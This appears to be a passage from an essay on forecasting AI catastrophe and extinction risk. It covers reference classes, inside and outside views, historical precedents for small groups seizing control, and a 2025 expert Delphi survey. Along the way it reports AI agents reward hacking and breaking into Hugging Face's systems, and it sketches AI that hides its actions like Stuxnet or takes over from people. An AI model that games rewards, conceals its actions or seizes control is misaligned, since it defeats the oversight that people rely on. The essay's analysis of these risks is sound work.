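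The argument still works against the claim that AI is dangerous simply because it is new, since very few new inventions have threatened the world.

### Can governments do without a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think there is no suitable reference class for human extinction caused by AI. Their argument is:

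1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a risk must be able to justify its estimate of that risk.
2. Forecasters can justify an estimate with past cases, a reliable theory or their own record of accurate forecasts.
3. They have none of these for extinction caused by AI.
4. So governments should not base policy on such estimates.

Astronomers can justify their estimates of how often large asteroid impacts should occur because they have observed thousands of small ones, and the same physics applies to both. Extrapolating from small events to large ones is much less reliable in human affairs. In Steinhardt's data, events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity happened about eight times a century. If events ten times as deadly were a tenth as common, as they are higher up his scale, one that killed at least 1% would happen every 125 years. There has actually been one about every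 50 years. Nobody knows whether a single relationship between severity and frequency covers both an AI agent that deletes a database and an AI system that kills millions of people.

A forecaster's track record is little help in judging their estimates of very unlikely events, because someone could be excellent at forecasting elections and still wildly exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, that forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to see the difference in their scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

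In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor making society more resilient, so that it can better limit the damage when something goes wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. These measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many products would then share the same weaknesses. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers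 had the same weaknesses.

A government can't avoid acting on a probability. Suppose a licensing rule would cost $10 billion and would reliably prevent a loss of $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if the chance of that loss is above 1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower, even if nobody writes down a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a comment under their 2024 essay, a reader similarly asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast without a reference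 class.

A policy of resilience also involves guesses about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor support the release of AI models that anyone can download, which would spread power more widely and help defenders. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and change course if necessary, but nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

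Their argument is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the probability of extinction, and to start with measures that are useful at any level of risk. It doesn't settle whether to adopt measures that only make sense if the risk is high.

### Every harm has a first time

In October 1988, no known worm had spread across the Internet, and in 1930, no aircraft was known to have been hijacked. Every new kind of harm is without precedent until its first case, so people would expect to see no past cases even just before the first one. The fact that AI has never caused a particular disaster is therefore weak evidence that it never will.

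In an invented dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) has a character ask Plato how the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly when every earlier flying machine had failed. Plato replies that things sometimes happen for the first time, but that this doesn't mean anyone can predict them.

Plato's reply is a good one, because false alarms have no precedent either. Suppose people fear 100 new harms, and ten of them will eventually happen. At the start, none of the 100 has happened, so learning this about any one of them leaves its chance at 10%. The argument refutes the claim that something won't happen because it never has, but it gives no reason to think that any particular harm is likely, so someone who expects an AI takeover needs other evidence.

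A technology's clean record is stronger evidence of safety when the technology has had many opportunities to cause harm. People have eaten irradiated food for decades, so the lack of resulting cancers is reassuring. Companies have used capable AI agents for only a few years, so a clean record there would be weaker evidence. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built an AI system that can outplan the world's governments, so the fact that no such system has taken over is no evidence about what one would do.

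In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) suggested a way to get a base rate even for unprecedented events. A researcher could collect predictions of events that the forecasters described as unlike anything before, then count how many came true and how long they took. Hanson was replying to Yudkowsky, who objected that anyone who chooses such a reference class already has a good idea of the answer they will get.

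Nobody seems to have counted how often warnings about unprecedented harms from technology proved correct. Mazur's follow-up of public controversies comes fairly close, but those warnings were about threats to health, and technology had often made people ill before.

### When a mechanism outweighs the record

Forecasters call an estimate based on similar past cases an *outside view*, and one based on how a thing works an *inside view*. The outside view is often more accurate. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they usually finished.

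Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, accepts this result but denies that it applies to AI. His argument is roughly:

1. Past cases are a good guide when the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other.
2. An AI system that improves itself doesn't resemble any past event that closely.
3. People know something about how such a system would work.
4. So reasoning about its workings can outweigh the record.

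Past student essays can be used to forecast the next one because they are much alike, but people disagree about which past cases to use for self-improving AI. One blogger compared it with prophecies of a new world, which he thought had never come true. Hanson compared it with the start of farming and industry, when growth suddenly sped up. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life. He called arguing over such comparisons "reference class tennis", and preferred to make weak and vague predictions by reasoning about causes.

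Earlier harms support him up to a point. Molina and Rowland had no recorded loss of ozone to extrapolate from, but they understood the chemistry and were largely right about CFCs. Other proposed mechanisms were wrong, such as Rollins's electrical theory of X-ray burns and the hydrogen theory of boiler explosions, though they probably seemed just as convincing to the people who held them. The CFC theory was better mainly because it relied on reactions that chemists could measure in a laboratory.

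Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue includes a similar condition. Engineers could design a rocket to reach the Moon before anyone had been there because they knew precisely how each part would behave. When people understand the parts less well, even a tentative conclusion requires "extremely lopsided" evidence, according to the dialogue. Nobody understands how a large AI model works internally as well as engineers understand a rocket, so the argument supports only modest confidence about what a superhuman system would do.

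Hanson's main reply is that even a crude outside view usually improves on the inside view. Simple formulas, for example, often beat the judgment of experts who know the details. But *Taboo “Outside View”*, a later essay from the same debate, argues that people use the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to justify much looser comparisons. Comparing self-improving AI to farming is much looser than comparing one student essay to another.

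*But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay by an unnamed author, also objects that the premise "AI is different" can't be refuted. In its account, when someone says that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, believers answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and less human. When someone points to a practical obstacle, they answer that enough intelligence would find a way around it. Because nobody has specified what the future system can't do, no fact about present systems counts against the premise. The essay adds that historians still disagree about the causes of events with full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system deserve even less trust.

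The best reply came in a comment from an AI agent called Luci. It argued that the same doubts apply to anyone who insists that AI resembles past technologies, because grouping AI with them is as hard to justify as setting it apart. This leaves wide uncertainty in both directions, which Luci considers a reason for caution when the stakes are high.

Parts of the case for danger are also testable. The 2016 warning about reward hacking, for example, could have proved wrong, but AI agents have since cheated in this way. No one has observed the later steps in the argument, in which a system takes control from people and keeps it.

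In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, James Miller (2026) argues that although a superintelligence has no precedent, the ways it could go wrong do. He lists thirteen of them and gives historical examples of each. For example, Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men, exploited a civil war, and quickly took apart the command structure that held the empire together. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up with its own army, taxes and laws.

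These cases show that a small, well-organised group can take over a much larger society, but not how often such attempts succeed, because Miller mostly chose cases in which the stronger side won. During Europe's division of Africa, one of his examples, Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army in 1896. Miller later agreed that including some successful defences would have made his essay stronger. With enough of them, a reader could begin to estimate how often the weaker side holds out.

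### Would AI give a warning?

People can survive a harm they failed to foresee if it starts small. Most new harms in the past started small, including hijacking and ransomware, and even steamboat explosions never threatened the whole country. Society learned from each of them, but slowly, and people were hurt in the meantime.

Some people fear that the first serious harm from AI could be too large to recover from. That risk depends partly on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to take decades. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads that slowly, people will see it fail in one industry before they depend on it in the next.

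Slow adoption gives less protection against an attack, though, because a company that takes years to adopt AI can still be attacked by somebody else's system in the meantime. Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI agents that broke into its computers in 2026.

Steinhardt's evidence on extinct animals suggests that the harm also depends on how gradual the exposure is. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly 34% of mammal species died out, compared with about 4% at the normal rate. Human hunters were probably the main cause in many places, with a changing climate contributing. The losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people and had time to develop defences. They were much worse in Australia and the Americas, where skilled hunters arrived suddenly.

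Frequent releases of slightly better AI models give people a chance to adapt, as African animals did. If a company made a large advance in secret and then released it or lost control of it, everyone else would have little chance to adapt, like the Australian animals.

Other features of AI could shorten the warning or make it useless:

- **Copying.** Car theft spread slowly because thieves had to go to each car. Copies of an AI model all have the same flaws and can run in thousands of places at once, so there may be almost no time between the first case and the thousandth.
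- **Concealment.** Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, sent false readings to the operators and spaced out the breakdowns so that they looked like ordinary wear. An AI system that hid its actions in this way could do harm for a long time before anyone recorded a case.
- **Dependence.** The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the Internet's networks, dates from 1989 and has no built-in security. Mistakes have cut off whole countries, but nobody can switch it off and replace it without stopping the Internet. Miller fears that AI could become just as hard to remove, so that a clear warning would come too late.

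People can also draw the wrong lesson from small accidents, as NASA did from the damaged seals on the space shuttle. AI companies could likewise get used to agents that break rules without doing much harm, when the harm is small only because the agents are not yet very capable.

Although developers can't change how easy software is to copy, they can release models in small steps, keep records that the models can't alter, publicly report their accidents and avoid using AI where nobody could switch it off. Each of these would make people more likely to notice the first serious failure and survive it.

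### Why nobody can look back on an extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case of a harm without warning, and no historical record can contain it. Anyone who studies history will therefore find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the past was.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. On 500 of them people are safe from extinction, and on the other 500 they have a 50% chance of going extinct each century. After five centuries, people survive on all of the safe planets and about 16 of the dangerous ones. Historians on all the surviving planets find no extinctions in their archives, so a historian on one of the dangerous planets could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safe.

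One objection is that a historian who knows these figures could conclude that their planet is probably safe, since 500 of the 516 surviving planets are. Philosophers disagree about whether the historian may treat their planet as a random pick from the survivors. If so, survival is some evidence of safety, but otherwise it is hard to learn anything about extinction from the fact that it hasn't happened yet.

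The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave most people alive. If a technology had killed 1% or even 10% of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it, so Steinhardt's list is fairly safe from this bias. People can also study the extinctions of other species. The fossil record suggests that a species lasts about a million years on average, which implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. But those species mostly faced natural dangers, so we can't use this figure to estimate how much risk AI adds.

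### What 272 experts thought in 2025

When there are no past cases to count, researchers can ask informed people what they expect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

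The list contained 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, then assuming that governments and companies take practical, affordable ones. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

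| Risk | Experts in this area | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, only five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

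"Catastrophic" in this study means something far less severe than extinction: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A million deaths is about one-eightieth of Steinhardt's threshold. At their 2024 rate, fires in the United States would do about $95 billion of damage in five years, just under the study's financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

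The risks can also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. For example, a single cyberattack by a powerful AI system could count under several headings. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but with overlap it could be much lower. The experts gave no estimate for all the risks combined.

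The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general. Saeri and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI risks, not for their forecasting record, and some had volunteered. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 took part. Specialists may also overrate the danger in their own field. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, which had one of the highest figures in the scenario with precautions. The "practical precautions" were vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

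Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' opinions and publish the averages. The Delphi study is only partly open to this criticism, because it also published the experts' reasons. But the reasons are still opinions, and the experts gave them before the break-in at Hugging Face and most of the other incidents of 2026.

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no past frequencies (dangerous capabilities, AI that pursues its own goals and the concentration of power) than about harms with a longer record, such as cybercrime.
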